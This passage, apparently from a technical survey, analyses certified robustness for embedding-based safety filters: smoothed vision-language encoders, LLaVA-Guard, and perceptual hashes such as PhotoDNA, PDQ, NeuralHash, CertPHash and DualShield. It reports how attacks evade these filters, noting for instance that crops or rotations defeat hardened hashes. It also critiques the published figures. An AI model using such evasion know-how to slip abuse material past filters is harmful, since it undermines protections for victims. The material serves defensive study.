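As long as the attacked embedding's cosine with z stays above γ, it cannot have reached the plane, so t_y still beats t_k. Taking the largest γ over all rivals covers every label, which avoids the error with a third prototype in Pautov and colleagues' theorem. Setting the bound from the previous theorem equal to this γ and solving for ε gives the retrieval radius

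**σ[Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2)].**

S does not depend on the labels. After adding a label, an operator only has to recompute γ.

In an invented example, a picture scores 0.30 for its best label and 0.25 for the runner-up, and the two labels' text embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Then h = 0.05/√0.4 ≈ 0.079 and γ ≈ 0.997, so the embedding can turn by only 4.5 degrees before the label may change. For the certified radius to be above zero, S must exceed (1 + 0.997)/2, or about 0.998. CLIP's average feature radius of 0.455 corresponds to an S of about 0.94, so a typical image in that table would have no certificate for these two labels, even with the denoiser and mapper.

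Threshold filters have a similar problem. Xia and colleagues also show that if an embedding at angle α from a stored vector turns by at most Δ, its score stays between cos(α + Δ) and cos(α − Δ). A score of 0.30 corresponds to 72.5 degrees and a threshold of 0.25 to 75.5 degrees, so the embedding can turn by up to 3 degrees without its score falling below the threshold. S would have to exceed 0.9993 to guarantee this.

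### Labels that lie close together

If the gap between the scores stays at 0.05, raising ρ from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the critical cosine from 0.997 to 0.987, which makes certification easier. In practice, the gap shrinks as the labels become more similar, which makes certification harder, because a picture tends to match two similar descriptions almost equally well. The gap can never be larger than the distance between the two text embeddings.

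The effect is clearer when a picture's embedding equals the text embedding of its label. The scores are then 1 and ρ, and γ simplifies to √((1 + ρ)/2).

| Cosine between the two labels | Critical cosine | S needed for any radius | Radius at S = 0.94, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.707 | 0.854 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.866 | 0.933 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.949 | 0.974 | none |
| 0.95 | 0.987 | 0.994 | none |

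Even an image that matches a label's text perfectly has no certificate at S = 0.94 if another label's text has a cosine of 0.8 with that text. A filter can certify some of these images by ignoring rival labels that lead to the same decision. If "a knife" and "a dagger" are both forbidden, it doesn't matter which one the image matches, so the maximum over rival labels need only include the permitted ones.

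Sampling error also matters more when the required score is high. Xia and colleagues estimate S from 10,000 noisy copies. For 99.9% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of a sample average, would require subtracting about 0.019 from that estimate. The result could never exceed 0.981, so no picture could reach 0.998. Making the subtracted amount small enough would take more than a million copies, although bounds that use the observed spread of the scores could need far fewer.

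### ImageNet classes and COCO captions

Xia and colleagues tested both wide and narrow margins. For ImageNet, they trained a small extra layer, called a head, that turns the image embedding into a unit vector and compares it with one learned prototype for each of the 50 classes. For MS COCO, a set of photographs with captions, they left the encoders unchanged and looked up the closest caption.

On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.82 for CLIP, 1.14 for SigLIP 2 and 0.91 for EVA-CLIP. A vote over noisy copies gave 0.83, 1.23 and 0.83, so certifying through the embedding reduced the radius slightly or not at all here.

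Xia and colleagues attribute the large radii to the wide margins between prototypes, which let an embedding move a long way without changing the ranking, but the margins can't fully explain the radii. Even with the widest possible margin (γ = 0), a radius of 1.00 at σ = 0.5 requires an S of at least 0.977, which corresponds to a feature radius of 0.66. Only 9.2% of CLIP's embeddings had a feature radius of 0.625 or more, yet 50.0% of the ImageNet predictions had a certified radius of 1.00. Xia and colleagues presumably measured S on the head's output, which can be much steadier than the embedding because the head only has to distinguish 50 classes.

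On COCO, the average radius for the top caption peaked at σ = 0.25, reaching 0.100 for CLIP and 0.141 for SigLIP 2. At that noise level, CLIP's ordinary lookup found a correct caption for 56.1% of photographs, and 19.6% had a correct caption with a certified radius of at least 0.125. Xia and colleagues explain that many captions overlap in meaning, so the hardest wrong caption often lies close to the right one. A filter that stores text embeddings of forbidden concepts resembles this experiment more than the ImageNet one, unless its operator has enough labelled pictures to train a head.

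Some of the COCO figures are hard to reconcile with small margins. For CLIP at σ = 0.25, the certified share was 9.3% at radii of both 0.375 and 0.5. On ImageNet photographs, the cosine bound at this noise level never reached 0.5 for a change of 0.5. If COCO photographs behave similarly, the certificates at 0.5 would need critical cosines below 0.5, and therefore extremely wide margins. In the same table, the share certified to keep the right caption among the top five (17.3% at radius 0.125) is also lower than the share certified to keep it first (19.6%), although a caption that stays first is also in the top five. The averages may therefore be too high or too low.

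### Attacks beyond the certified radius

Xia and colleagues also attacked the smoothed encoders with full access to the encoder, denoiser and mapper. They tried to minimise the cosine between the embeddings of the attacked and clean images. The table shows the percentage of images for which this cosine stayed above 0.5. PGD is a standard gradient attack, and APGD is a stronger version that adapts its step size.

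| l2 norm of change | CLIP, PGD | CLIP, APGD | SigLIP 2, APGD | EVA-CLIP, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.2 |
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 57.2 |
| 2 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 30.2 |
| 4 | 98.8 | 58.2 | 45.8 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 16 | 34.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

At a norm of 0.5, the certificate covered 37.2% of images for CLIP, while neither attack succeeded on any. Part of this gap comes from the proof, which uses only S and so has to allow for the worst encoder with that score. Such an encoder would map every noisy image on one side of a plane in pixel space to f(x) and every noisy image on the other side to −f(x), so an attacker would only have to push the noisy images across that plane. Real encoders are unlikely to behave like this. The bound also treats harmless scatter around f(x) as a shift.

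The rest of the gap is due to the attacks, but its size is unknown. At a norm of 8, PGD left 79.8% of CLIP's embeddings above 0.5, while APGD left only 5.4%, so an even stronger attack might succeed at smaller norms.

Accuracy on ImageNet changed far less. CLIP with its trained head classified 86.8% of images correctly under APGD with changes of norm 0.5, and 86.2% with changes of norm 16. This is weak evidence of robustness, because Xia and colleagues describe these as feature-space attacks, which are designed to move the embedding rather than to produce a wrong label. An attack aimed directly at the head's decision could lower accuracy further.

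They also smoothed the image encoder of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, using only eight noisy copies. The FOA attack, which tried to make the model name a chosen wrong class, reduced the original model's accuracy to 3.8% when it could change each pixel value by up to 16/255. The smoothed model's accuracy was 87.2% at the same limit and 35.2% at 32/255. These results are empirical, not certified. Smoothing increased the time per image from 0.53 to 0.89 seconds, which is practical for many filters.

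### Changes outside the pixel radius

Users of an image generator usually control the prompt rather than the output pixels. A new prompt can produce a completely different picture, well outside any small pixel radius. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses text prompts to define changes in meaning and certifies intervals along which a model's prediction stays the same. These intervals measure the extent of the described change, so they can't be converted into a pixel radius.

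Sometimes a user submits a picture and a text that are each harmless alone but hateful together. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies a classifier for such pairs, LLaVA-Guard, which is a multimodal model rather than an embedding lookup. Separate certificates for the picture and the text are not enough, because an attacker can stay within both limits and still change the joint decision. The method therefore adds noise to both inputs and proves one bound for the combined change. On 100 pairs for which at least one of the tested methods gave a certificate, the average certified image radius was 3.76 when the attacker could also append one token (a word or part of a word).

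That radius is much larger than those for CLIP, mainly because the smoothed classifier blocks a pair if the probability of an "unsafe" answer under noise exceeds 0.0046%, instead of the usual 50%. If the text stays fixed and σ = 1, a pair that LLaVA-Guard labels unsafe in half of its noisy copies has a radius of about 3.9 under this rule and zero under a majority vote. The low threshold makes evasion difficult, but it also blocks a harmless pair if LLaVA-Guard labels more than about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies unsafe.

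## CertPHash: training a perceptual hash whose matches can be verified

Some filters only have to recognise copies of particular images, such as photographs of child sexual abuse that investigators have already identified. A checksum would miss a copy with one altered pixel, so these filters use *perceptual hashing*, which turns an image into a short code that should change little when someone resizes, recompresses or lightly edits the image. The filter compares the code of each upload with a list of stored codes and reports a match if any of them lies within a set distance, which for codes made of bits is the number of bits that differ. The code is therefore an embedding, and the match is a threshold lookup.

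### The deployed hashes

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe the main systems in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which produces a code of 144 numbers, in 2009. Its users include Gmail, Facebook, Reddit and the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Facebook open-sourced PDQ, which produces a 256-bit code, in 2019. PDQ shrinks an image to 64×64 grey pixels, measures 256 coarse patterns of light and dark in it, and sets one bit for each pattern according to whether its value is above the median.

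Apple presented NeuralHash, a neural network with a 96-bit output, in 2021. It was meant to check photographs on users' devices, before they reached iCloud, against a list of known abuse images. Apple withdrew the plan after criticism over privacy and security, but NeuralHash is still on its devices. In 2026, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel reported visibly different, unmodified images with identical NeuralHash codes, and others with very similar PhotoDNA codes.

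*CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains neural networks to imitate these hashes so that a verifier can prove that small changes to an image cannot break a match. It uses match thresholds from earlier research: a total difference of 1,800 for PhotoDNA (12.5 per number on average), 90 bits for PDQ and 20 bits for NeuralHash. The PDQ threshold is generous, which makes evasion easier to rule out. The documentation of a PDQ implementation on pkg.go.dev lists 31 bits as the recommended value. At 90 bits, roughly one in a million pairs of random 256-bit codes would match by chance, so an unrelated image could easily match something on a list of a million codes.

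### Interval bound propagation

CertPHash uses *interval bound propagation* to compute how far the code can move when every pixel changes by at most ε. It needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor noisy copies of the image. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) sets out the method, which replaces every number in the network with a range.

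Take an image of two pixels with values 0.5 and 0.3, and let each change by up to 0.1. The pixels then lie in [0.4, 0.6] and [0.2, 0.4]. The network has two neurons:

- the first adds the pixels, so its value lies in [0.6, 1.0];
- the second subtracts the second pixel from the first, so its value lies in [0.0, 0.4].

A ReLU changes nothing here, because neither value can be negative. The output is the sum of the two neurons, so it lies in [0.6, 1.4]. For the unchanged image, the output is 1.0. If this number is the image's code and the match threshold is 0.5, the method has proved that no permitted change can break the match, because the code moves by at most 0.4.

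The true range of the output is only [0.8, 1.2]. The second pixel cancels out when the two neurons are added, but the intervals don't record that both neurons depend on it. The first neuron reaches its maximum when the second pixel is 0.4 and the second neuron when that pixel is 0.2, so they can't both reach their maximum at once. With a threshold of 0.3, every permitted change would still leave a match, but interval bounds could not prove it. CertPHash also uses linear bound propagation, which takes more computation and expresses each neuron's limits as linear functions of the inputs. In this example, the second pixel's terms would cancel, giving the exact range.

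In a real layer, the centre of each interval passes through the weights as usual, and its half-width is multiplied by their absolute values. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. In an ordinary deep network, the excess width accumulates from layer to layer, and the final intervals are often too wide to prove anything. But the bounds can be included in the training loss, and Gowal and colleagues found that training this way makes them fairly tight.

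In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report that interval-bound methods still give the best results in certified training, although the resulting networks are generally much less accurate on unaltered data than ordinarily trained ones.

### Four training aims

The training data are images paired with the codes that PhotoDNA or PDQ gives them. For an image x with code y, the basic loss is the sum of the absolute differences between the network's output f(x) and y. Many of the images also undergo up to two random transformations, such as rotations, crops, flips, colour changes or JPEG compression, but keep their original codes as targets. The network thus learns to imitate the hash and ignore ordinary edits.

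To resist evasion, CertPHash replaces this loss with an upper bound on it under the worst permitted change to x. If the bound is e, the codes of the original and altered images are each within e of y, so they are at most 2e apart.

To resist collisions, CertPHash takes pairs of different images from each training batch and computes a lower bound on the distance between their codes under the worst permitted change. If that bound is below the match threshold Δ, CertPHash adds the difference to the loss. For example, if one image's one-number code lies in [0.6, 1.4] and another's in [2.0, 2.4], the codes are at least 0.6 apart, so with Δ = 1 the penalty is 0.4. If the intervals overlap, the lower bound is zero and the penalty is Δ.

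The remaining term keeps the intervals usable early in training, while ε rises gradually from zero to its target. It has two parts, which CertPHash adapts from *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021). One penalises hidden layers whose intervals have become too wide on average. The other balances the contributions of active neurons and of those that the ReLU sets to zero. The complete loss is

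L = L_evasion + λ · L_collision + μ · L_stability,

with λ = 1 by default. The weight μ starts at 0.5 for photographs and falls to zero by the end of the warm-up.

### Forward bounds against evasion

After training, the verifier computes the range that each number in the code of a listed image x can take when every pixel may change by up to ε. It then adds up the largest possible difference from f(x) for each number. If the total is at most Δ, no such change can evade the match. The share of test images that pass is the *certified no-evasion rate*.

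The main test used 10,000 photographs from COCO, shrunk to 64×64 pixels, and a network with about three million parameters that imitates PhotoDNA. The columns give the largest permitted change to any pixel value.

| Training | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.40% | 57.28% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, at 8/255 | 99.96% | 97.44% | 40.66% | 0.01% |
| CertPHash, at 1/255 | 100% | 100% | 93.93% | 79.51% |
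| CertPHash, at 8/255 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A change of eight levels in every pixel of such an image has an l2 norm of about 3.5, far more than any l2 radius that RetrievalGuard could certify. The certificate also holds for a full-size upload if the filter shrinks the upload by averaging neighbouring pixels, because an average can't change by more than the largest change in its pixels. Unlike with smoothing, the filter runs the network only once per image. Training took about six hours on one graphics card, compared with just over one hour for ordinary training.

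The 0.01% for adversarial training means that the verifier could not rule out evasion for nearly every match, not that attackers could achieve it. Yang and colleagues therefore also ran attacks, with an average l2 norm of about 3.7 and a largest pixel change of about 9/255. These evaded the match for 89% of images with ordinary training, 69% with adversarial training and 1% with CertPHash. CertPHash does have an advantage, but a smaller one than the certified rates suggest.

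The certificate covers comparisons between the network's outputs for the original and altered images. It doesn't cover comparisons with the codes that PhotoDNA originally produced, so an operator would have to recompute the list of codes with the new network, which requires the images themselves.

### A hash that can't be evaded

At the same pixel limit of 8/255, Gowal and colleagues' best classifier for CIFAR-10 was certifiably correct on about 32% of test images. CertPHash's 100% is for an easier requirement, because a hash passes the evasion test if its code stays near its original value, while a classifier has to give the right label.

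A hash that gives every image the same code has a certified no-evasion rate of 100% for changes of any size, because editing an image never changes its code. But it is useless, since every holiday photograph matches every listed image. A network that gives different images slightly different codes has the same problem if those differences are smaller than the threshold. Evasion certificates therefore need to be paired with evidence that unrelated images don't match.

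CertPHash's collision term is meant to prevent this during training. When Yang and colleagues set its weight, λ, to zero, false matches between different images became common. A weight of 0.1 or more reduced them, but a weight of 10 also made the hash slightly worse at recognising transformed copies, especially vertically flipped ones.

### Inverse bounds against collision

To produce a collision certificate, the verifier starts from a given code and looks for a region of input space that contains every image whose code would match it. CertPHash uses the method from *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023). Finding the exact set of matching images is intractable in general, so the method computes a simpler region guaranteed to enclose that set. It repeatedly tightens the limits on each layer's values, using both the permitted inputs and the required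 output.

For example, when pixel values are between 0 and 1, the two-neuron network outputs the first pixel plus the larger of the two pixels. With a match threshold of 0.1, an image matches the code 1.0 if its output is between 0.9 and 1.1, which requires the first pixel to be at most 0.55. To match the code 1.8, the output must be at least 1.7, and since neither pixel can exceed 1, the first pixel must be at least 0.7. These ranges don't overlap, so no image can match both codes.

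The enclosing regions can be much larger than the sets of matching images. For example, the first region contains the image (0.1, 0.2), whose output is only 0.3. Two regions may therefore overlap even when no image matches both codes, so an overlap does not prove a collision.

If the regions for two images are disjoint, no image can match both of their codes. An attacker could still change the second image enough that it matches the first image's code instead of its own. The evasion certificate guarantees that the second image still matches its own code if no pixel changes by more than 8/255, so within that limit it can't also match the first. Both guarantees are needed to rule out collisions from small changes.

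With a low threshold, this conclusion sometimes follows without inverse bounds. By the triangle inequality, one image can match two codes only if they are at most 2Δ apart. At PDQ's recommended threshold of 31, the limit is 62 bits, while random 256-bit codes differ by 128 on average. At a threshold of 90, the limit is 180 bits, so most pairs of codes could in principle share a match.

### The 95% no-collision rate

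In their summary, Yang and colleagues report 100% no-evasion and 95% no-collision at 8/255, compared with 0.01% and 0% for adversarial training. The evasion and collision results come from different models. The evasion result is for a network using COCO photographs and PhotoDNA codes. The inverse bounds required too much computation for that network, so the collision result is for a four-layer network that approximates PDQ codes of MNIST digits, which are 28×28 greyscale images. At the threshold of 90, its certified no-collision rate was 95.41%, and lowering the threshold to 1 raised the rate to 98.25%. The same kind of network had a no-evasion rate of 99.90% at 8/255.

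The collision figure is hard to interpret. To keep the bounds tight, the verifier searched only inputs within 96/255 of each original digit in every pixel. Two different digits usually have at least one pixel that is nearly black in one and nearly white in the other. No image can be within 96/255 of both digits at that pixel, so the two search regions can't overlap, regardless of the network. As described, this procedure should give almost any network a rate close to 100%. But the networks with ordinary and adversarial training both scored 0%, so the actual test presumably differed from the published description.

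The definition also excludes pairs of images whose codes already match before any attack. A constant hash gives every image the same code, so every pair is excluded and the hash would satisfy the collision condition as well as the evasion condition. Detecting such a hash requires a separate count of matches between unaltered, unrelated images.

Collision attacks on CertPHash's MNIST network succeeded for 21% of image pairs, compared with 100% for ordinary training and 57% for adversarial training. The largest pixel change in the attacks on CertPHash averaged about 13/255. These attacks exceeded the evasion certificate's limit of 8/255, so they don't contradict it. On COCO, where collisions required much larger changes, CertPHash's 19% success rate was close to the 22% for adversarial training.

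### Ranking copies without separating them

Yang and colleagues measure a hash's usefulness by ROC-AUC, the probability that a transformed copy of an image is closer to the original than a transformed copy of a different image is. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Across 16 transformations of COCO photographs, CertPHash averaged 0.98, compared with 0.93 for PhotoDNA, 0.92 for PDQ and 0.84 for NeuralHash. This CertPHash model was trained at 1/255 rather than the headline certificate's 8/255, but the training limit had little effect on usefulness in the ablations.

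They also trained models on 50,000 explicit images and 50,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. The model trained at 8/255 had an average ROC-AUC of 0.911, compared with 0.802 for NeuralHash, and a no-evasion rate of 100% on explicit images. Attacks meant to make a face match an explicit image succeeded for 0.04% of faces at 16/255 and 21.28% at 32/255.

ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the distances, not on the match threshold. Dividing every number in every hash code by 100 would leave the ROC-AUC unchanged, but nearly every pair of images would then match at a fixed threshold. A hash can therefore have a high ROC-AUC and still barely distinguish between images at the threshold used for the certificates.

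Later measurements suggest that this happened to the PDQ models. *Double Down on Defense* found that unrelated images matched in 100% of cases with CertPHash's PDQ version and in 5.9% with its PhotoDNA version. In *RD-PHash*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues measured how evenly each bit of the code was split between 0 and 1 across 1,000 COCO photographs. On a scale where 1 is an even split, PDQ scored 1.00 and two CertPHash versions scored 0.50 and 0.43.

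The average entropy per bit limits how far apart the codes can be on average. If a bit is 1 for a share p of the images, two randomly chosen images differ in that bit with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most half the bit's entropy. With an average entropy of 0.50, two 256-bit codes therefore differ by at most 64 bits on average, well below the threshold of 90, so most unrelated photographs would probably match. An evasion certificate for such a model has little value, even if its proof is correct.

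### Crops, rotations and recompression

The certificates cover only changes to individual pixel values, up to the stated limit. They don't cover cropping, rotation, flipping, changes of perspective or large colour changes. Even a one-pixel shift can exceed the limit. JPEG recompression is covered only when it changes no pixel by more than the limit. An operator can check this for a particular copy but can't assume it for all copies.

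Robustness to these edits comes from the random transformations in training, and the evidence for it is empirical. CertPHash's ROC-AUC stayed above 0.95 for rotations of up to 32 degrees. It was above 0.99 for crops that kept more than 48 of the 64 pixels on each side, but fell to 0.84 when the crop kept only 32. Without transformations in training, the network recognised far fewer geometrically altered copies. Allowing up to five transformations per image instead of two also reduced recognition and raised the false match rate from zero to between 4% and 10%. Raising the stability term's μ from zero to 0.5 increased recognition by 20% for crops and 50% for horizontal flips.

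An attacker can also combine an edit with a small perturbation. Suppose a crop moves a PDQ-style code 70 bits from the listed one. The copy still matches at a threshold of 90, but it can move only 20 bits further before the match fails. The certificate for the original image relied on all 90 bits, so it doesn't cover the cropped copy. The operator would have to verify that copy separately, and can't do so in advance for every crop an attacker might choose.

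## DualShield: certifying the match decision of an existing hash

CertPHash's certificates require a new network and a list of codes recomputed with it. DualShield, which *Double Down on Defense* introduced in August 2026, certifies the match decision of a platform's existing hash without changing the hash. It counts how often noisy versions of two images still match, and ignores how far a code lies inside the match threshold. It therefore doesn't need the hash to have a finite Lipschitz constant, which most such hashes lack because a tiny change to an image can flip a bit of its code.

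### A vote on noisy pairs

Suppose a platform holds a reference image and someone uploads a query image. DualShield adds independent Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to every value of both images, on a scale from 0 to 1, then hashes them and checks whether the codes match. In the experiments, two codes match if at most 20% of their bits differ. DualShield first tests 100 noisy pairs to see which decision is more common, then 5,000 new pairs to estimate how common it is.

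If the decision is a match, let p be a lower confidence bound on the probability that a noisy pair matches. The certified radius is then

**r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).**

For example, if 4,900 of the 5,000 pairs match, the true probability is at least 0.973 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is about 0.19.

This is the usual smoothing formula for two labels. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved it and showed that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone. The worst case is again a flat boundary, where moving the query by r ties the vote.

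### From the pair to the query

The theorem applies to a single input, but DualShield adds noise to two images, so the images must first be joined end to end into one vector. A change δ to the query alone becomes a change (0, δ) to this vector, with zeros for the reference. Both changes have the same l2 norm, so a radius of 0.19 for the pair is also a radius of 0.19 for the query. The certificate also covers changes to both images if their combined norm stays below r, but DualShield assumes that the attacker can change only the query.

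This result doesn't require noise on the reference. Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any function of the noisy input, including a random one, so an operator could add noise only to the query and compare its hash with a fixed stored code. That would matter to platforms that receive lists of codes without the original images, since they have no reference image to add noise to. DualShield does not test this version.

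### Hardening the reference before publication

Some images match their own copies less reliably under noise than others. DualShield therefore also changes each reference image slightly, a step its developers call hardening. The platform then publishes the hardened image and keeps it as the reference.

Hardening changes an image's pixels over 200 small steps, in the direction that makes noisy and attacked copies match more reliably, with penalties for matching unrelated images and for distorting the picture. No pixel value may change by more than 16/255. The hash function stays the same, and DualShield computes the certificate afterwards from the function's actual decisions. If hardening raises p, the certified radius grows.

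The method assumes that an attacker can obtain only the hardened version of an image. This is plausible for a photographer whose platform hardens every picture before displaying it, but not for abuse images already in circulation or for a user who uploads a prohibited picture and keeps the original file. The original may differ from the hardened reference by up to about 56 in l2 norm, so a certificate for copies of the hardened image doesn't cover it.

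### Results on eight hashes

The experiments covered Apple's NeuralHash, five other learned hashes or image descriptors (DINOHash, HybridHash, SSCD, SimDINO and ViT2Hash), and two CertPHash models (C-PDNA, which imitates PhotoDNA, and C-PDQ, which imitates PDQ). For each hash, they used 300 reference-query pairs, built from 100 images each from ImageNet, COCO and a set of Stable Diffusion pictures.

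The white-box attacker knew the hash, the threshold and the defence. Averaged over the eight hashes and three attack sizes, the evasion rate was 98.6% without protection, 43.8% with smoothing alone and 11.8% with both smoothing and hardening. The table gives the averages for each attack size. Its second column shows how many grey levels, out of 255, each colour value would change by if the attacker spread the change evenly.

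| Largest l2 norm | Even change per value | No protection | Smoothing | Smoothing and hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 levels | 95.9% | 25.5% | 0.1% |
| 90 | 26 levels | 99.9% | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| 180 | 52 levels | 100% | 60.8% | 30.8% |

The averages combine very different results. At a norm of 180, attacks evaded the fully protected SimDINO for 98.3% of images and NeuralHash for 60.0%, but HybridHash for only 3.0%.

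A black-box attacker, who could only query the hash for scores and had at most 1,500 queries per image, evaded the unprotected hashes 20.6% of the time. Smoothing lowered this only slightly, to 18.0%, while adding hardening lowered it to 1.3%.

The white-box figures may also be too favourable. The attack ran for 300 gradient steps from three random starts, and DualShield then evaluated the result with fresh noise. The published protocol doesn't mention averaging the attack's gradients over noisy copies, although the hardening step does this. An attacker who targeted the noisy vote this way might succeed more often.

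### The sampling ceiling of 0.2993

Hardening raised the average certified radius from 0.252 to 0.299. Seven of the eight hashes ended with the same average, 0.2993, and NeuralHash with 0.2987. Such different hashes are unlikely to be equally robust. Their averages match because 0.2993 is the largest radius that 5,000 votes can certify at this noise level.

Suppose all 5,000 noisy pairs match. If the true probability of a match is p, this happens with probability p⁵⁰⁰⁰. A confidence level of 99.9% rules out every p for which a unanimous vote would have a probability below 0.001, so the lower bound is

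p = 0.001^(1/5000) ≈ 0.99862,

and r = 0.1 × Φ⁻¹(0.99862) ≈ 0.2993. A single dissenting vote reduces the radius to about 0.290. For an average to round to 0.2993, at least 298 of the 300 votes must have been unanimous.

The averages therefore can't be used to rank the protected hashes, and the true radii may be much larger. The results before hardening are more informative. With smoothing alone, 51.3% of NeuralHash pairs and 69.0% of SSCD pairs had a certified radius of at least 0.2. With hardening added, the share was 100% for every hash.

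More votes raise the ceiling only slowly. It would be 0.364 with 50,000 votes and 0.419 with 500,000. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet picture. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify all 50,000 ImageNet test pictures this way at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Ordinary decisions need fewer copies, because finding the winner of a vote doesn't require a precise estimate of p. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds per picture, though it gave no answer for 12% of them.

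The ceiling is also proportional to σ, so doubling σ would raise the ceiling to about 0.6. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images stay recognisable under more noise, and they used σ of up to 1 on ImageNet. But they trained their classifiers on noisy images. DualShield takes each hash as it is, and even at σ = 0.1, smoothing alone failed to certify a radius of 0.1 for 36% of NeuralHash pairs. Hardening for a higher noise level might help, but the developers used only σ = 0.1.

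### How small a norm of 0.3 is

DualShield's images have 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each, or 786,432 values. Changing every value by one grey level has an l2 norm of

√786,432 / 255 ≈ 3.48,

which is about twelve times the certified radius. Nobody would notice such a change. The certificate does cover a change of 76 levels in a single value, or of one level in about 5,800 values, which is 0.7% of them.

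Many harmless operations exceed this limit. If a program resizes an image and then rounds the new values to whole grey levels, the rounding errors alone have a norm of about 1.0. Recompression usually changes the image far more. Whether a processed copy still matches therefore almost always has to be tested.

The smallest attacks tested had a norm of 40, more than 130 times the certified radius, and the largest were about 600 times the radius. Since an attack limited to a norm of 40 can also use a smaller change, its failure is some evidence of robustness at smaller norms. But the developers did not report how often attacks with a norm near 0.3 succeed against the unprotected hashes, so it is unclear how many otherwise successful attacks the certificate rules out.

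An l2 limit also allows different changes from CertPHash's per-pixel limit. Suppose a filter shrinks a 512 × 512 upload to 64 × 64 by averaging 8 × 8 blocks. A change with l2 norm s can then shift a block's average by at most s/8, so every change with a norm of up to 0.25 stays within 8/255 after shrinking, and a CertPHash certificate at 8/255 covers it. That certificate also covers a change of eight levels in every value, which has a norm of 27.8 at full size. DualShield's advantage is that it works with hashes for which nobody can prove such a bound.

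### Missed crops and visible changes

The protected hashes miss more ordinary copies. For SSCD, the share of lightly transformed copies that no longer matched rose from 0.5% to 23.6%, averaged over seven types of edit. Almost all of the increase came from three of them:

| Edit, at the mildest setting | Original SSCD | Smoothing | Smoothing and hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 2.0% | 35.0% | 79.3% |
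| Rotation | 1.3% | 31.7% | 69.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 0.0% | 0.8% | 17.2% |

The mildest crop kept 90% of each side, and the mildest rotation was two degrees. Anyone with a photo editor can make these edits. For SSCD, DualShield reduced white-box evasion to 3.3% but raised the success rate of evasion by cropping to about four in five, so a platform worried about casual re-uploads would be worse off. The average rose to 8.9% for SimDINO and 7.7% for NeuralHash, and stayed below 4% for the other five hashes.

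Hardening also visibly alters some images. The developers measured this with SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. Hardened images averaged 0.99 for C-PDQ, 0.92 for C-PDNA, 0.70 for DINOHash and about 0.63 for ViT2Hash. The developers acknowledge visible differences in texture for DINOHash, and the ViT2Hash average is roughly the same as for unprotected images after an attack with a norm of 40. Photographers may not accept that much distortion in their published work. A platform can harden its images less, but it then loses some of the added robustness.

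### C-PDQ's 100% collision rate

The DualShield evaluation also included 2,000 random pairs of unrelated images drawn from 100 ImageNet pictures. This test produced the 100% match rate for C-PDQ, both with and without DualShield.

A looser threshold can't explain this. A 20% limit allows 51 of C-PDQ's 256 bits to differ, whereas Yang and colleagues used a threshold of 90, or 35%, in the original CertPHash experiments. If both thresholds count differing bits, every pair that matches at 51 also matches at 90.

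The training data may explain the collisions. The PDQ network in the original experiments was trained on handwritten digits, and the example commands for photographs in Yang and colleagues' published software use PhotoDNA instead. *Double Down on Defense* doesn't identify the trained network behind C-PDQ. If it was the digit network, the photographs were unlike anything in its training data, and the collisions are weak evidence about a CertPHash model trained on photographs. If it was trained on photographs, the collisions suggest that the training method failed to keep different images apart.

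The low bit entropy that Jiang and colleagues measured is inconclusive, because even the lower of their two values allows codes to differ by 55 bits on average, slightly more than the threshold of 51.

In either case, C-PDQ's other results have little value. It had the full certified radius, no successful attacks under DualShield and no missed crops or rotations, as one would expect from a hash that matches everything. Excluding C-PDQ raises the average white-box evasion rate under DualShield from 11.8% to 13.5%.

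C-PDNA's lower rate of 5.9% would also make it unusable with a long list. Yang and colleagues had reported false positive rates close to zero for their photograph networks, but they chose the threshold that gave the best ranking of copies, whereas DualShield uses a 20% rule.

Five of the other six hashes had no collisions under DualShield, and HybridHash had six. This test is too small to show that they would work at scale. A hash that matches one unrelated pair in 2,000 would have no collisions in this test more than a third of the time, but on a list of a million codes it would match an average harmless upload to 500 entries.

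## Verified regions around sentence embeddings

An image certificate can cover a continuous range of changes, because adding a small amount to any pixel gives another image. Text can change only in discrete steps, and even the smallest, altering one character, may move the embedding a long way. There are only finitely many sentences of up to, say, 200 characters, so their embeddings are separate points with no volume. A ball around one of them consists almost entirely of vectors that no sentence produces, and a close paraphrase may still lie outside it.

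Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues call this mismatch the *embedding gap* in *NLP verification* (2025; preprint 2024). In the narrow sense, the term means that many vectors correspond to no sentence, so nobody can translate a region of feature space back into a list of sentences. They also use it for encoders that place sentences with different meanings close together.

### From a sentence to a verified classifier

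Casadio and colleagues use two sets of English sentences. R-U-A-Robot has 6,800, half of which ask, or may be asking, whether the other party is human. The Medical set has 2,917, of which 1,417 are medical queries. In both sets, the positive class is the one a chatbot's filter has to catch.

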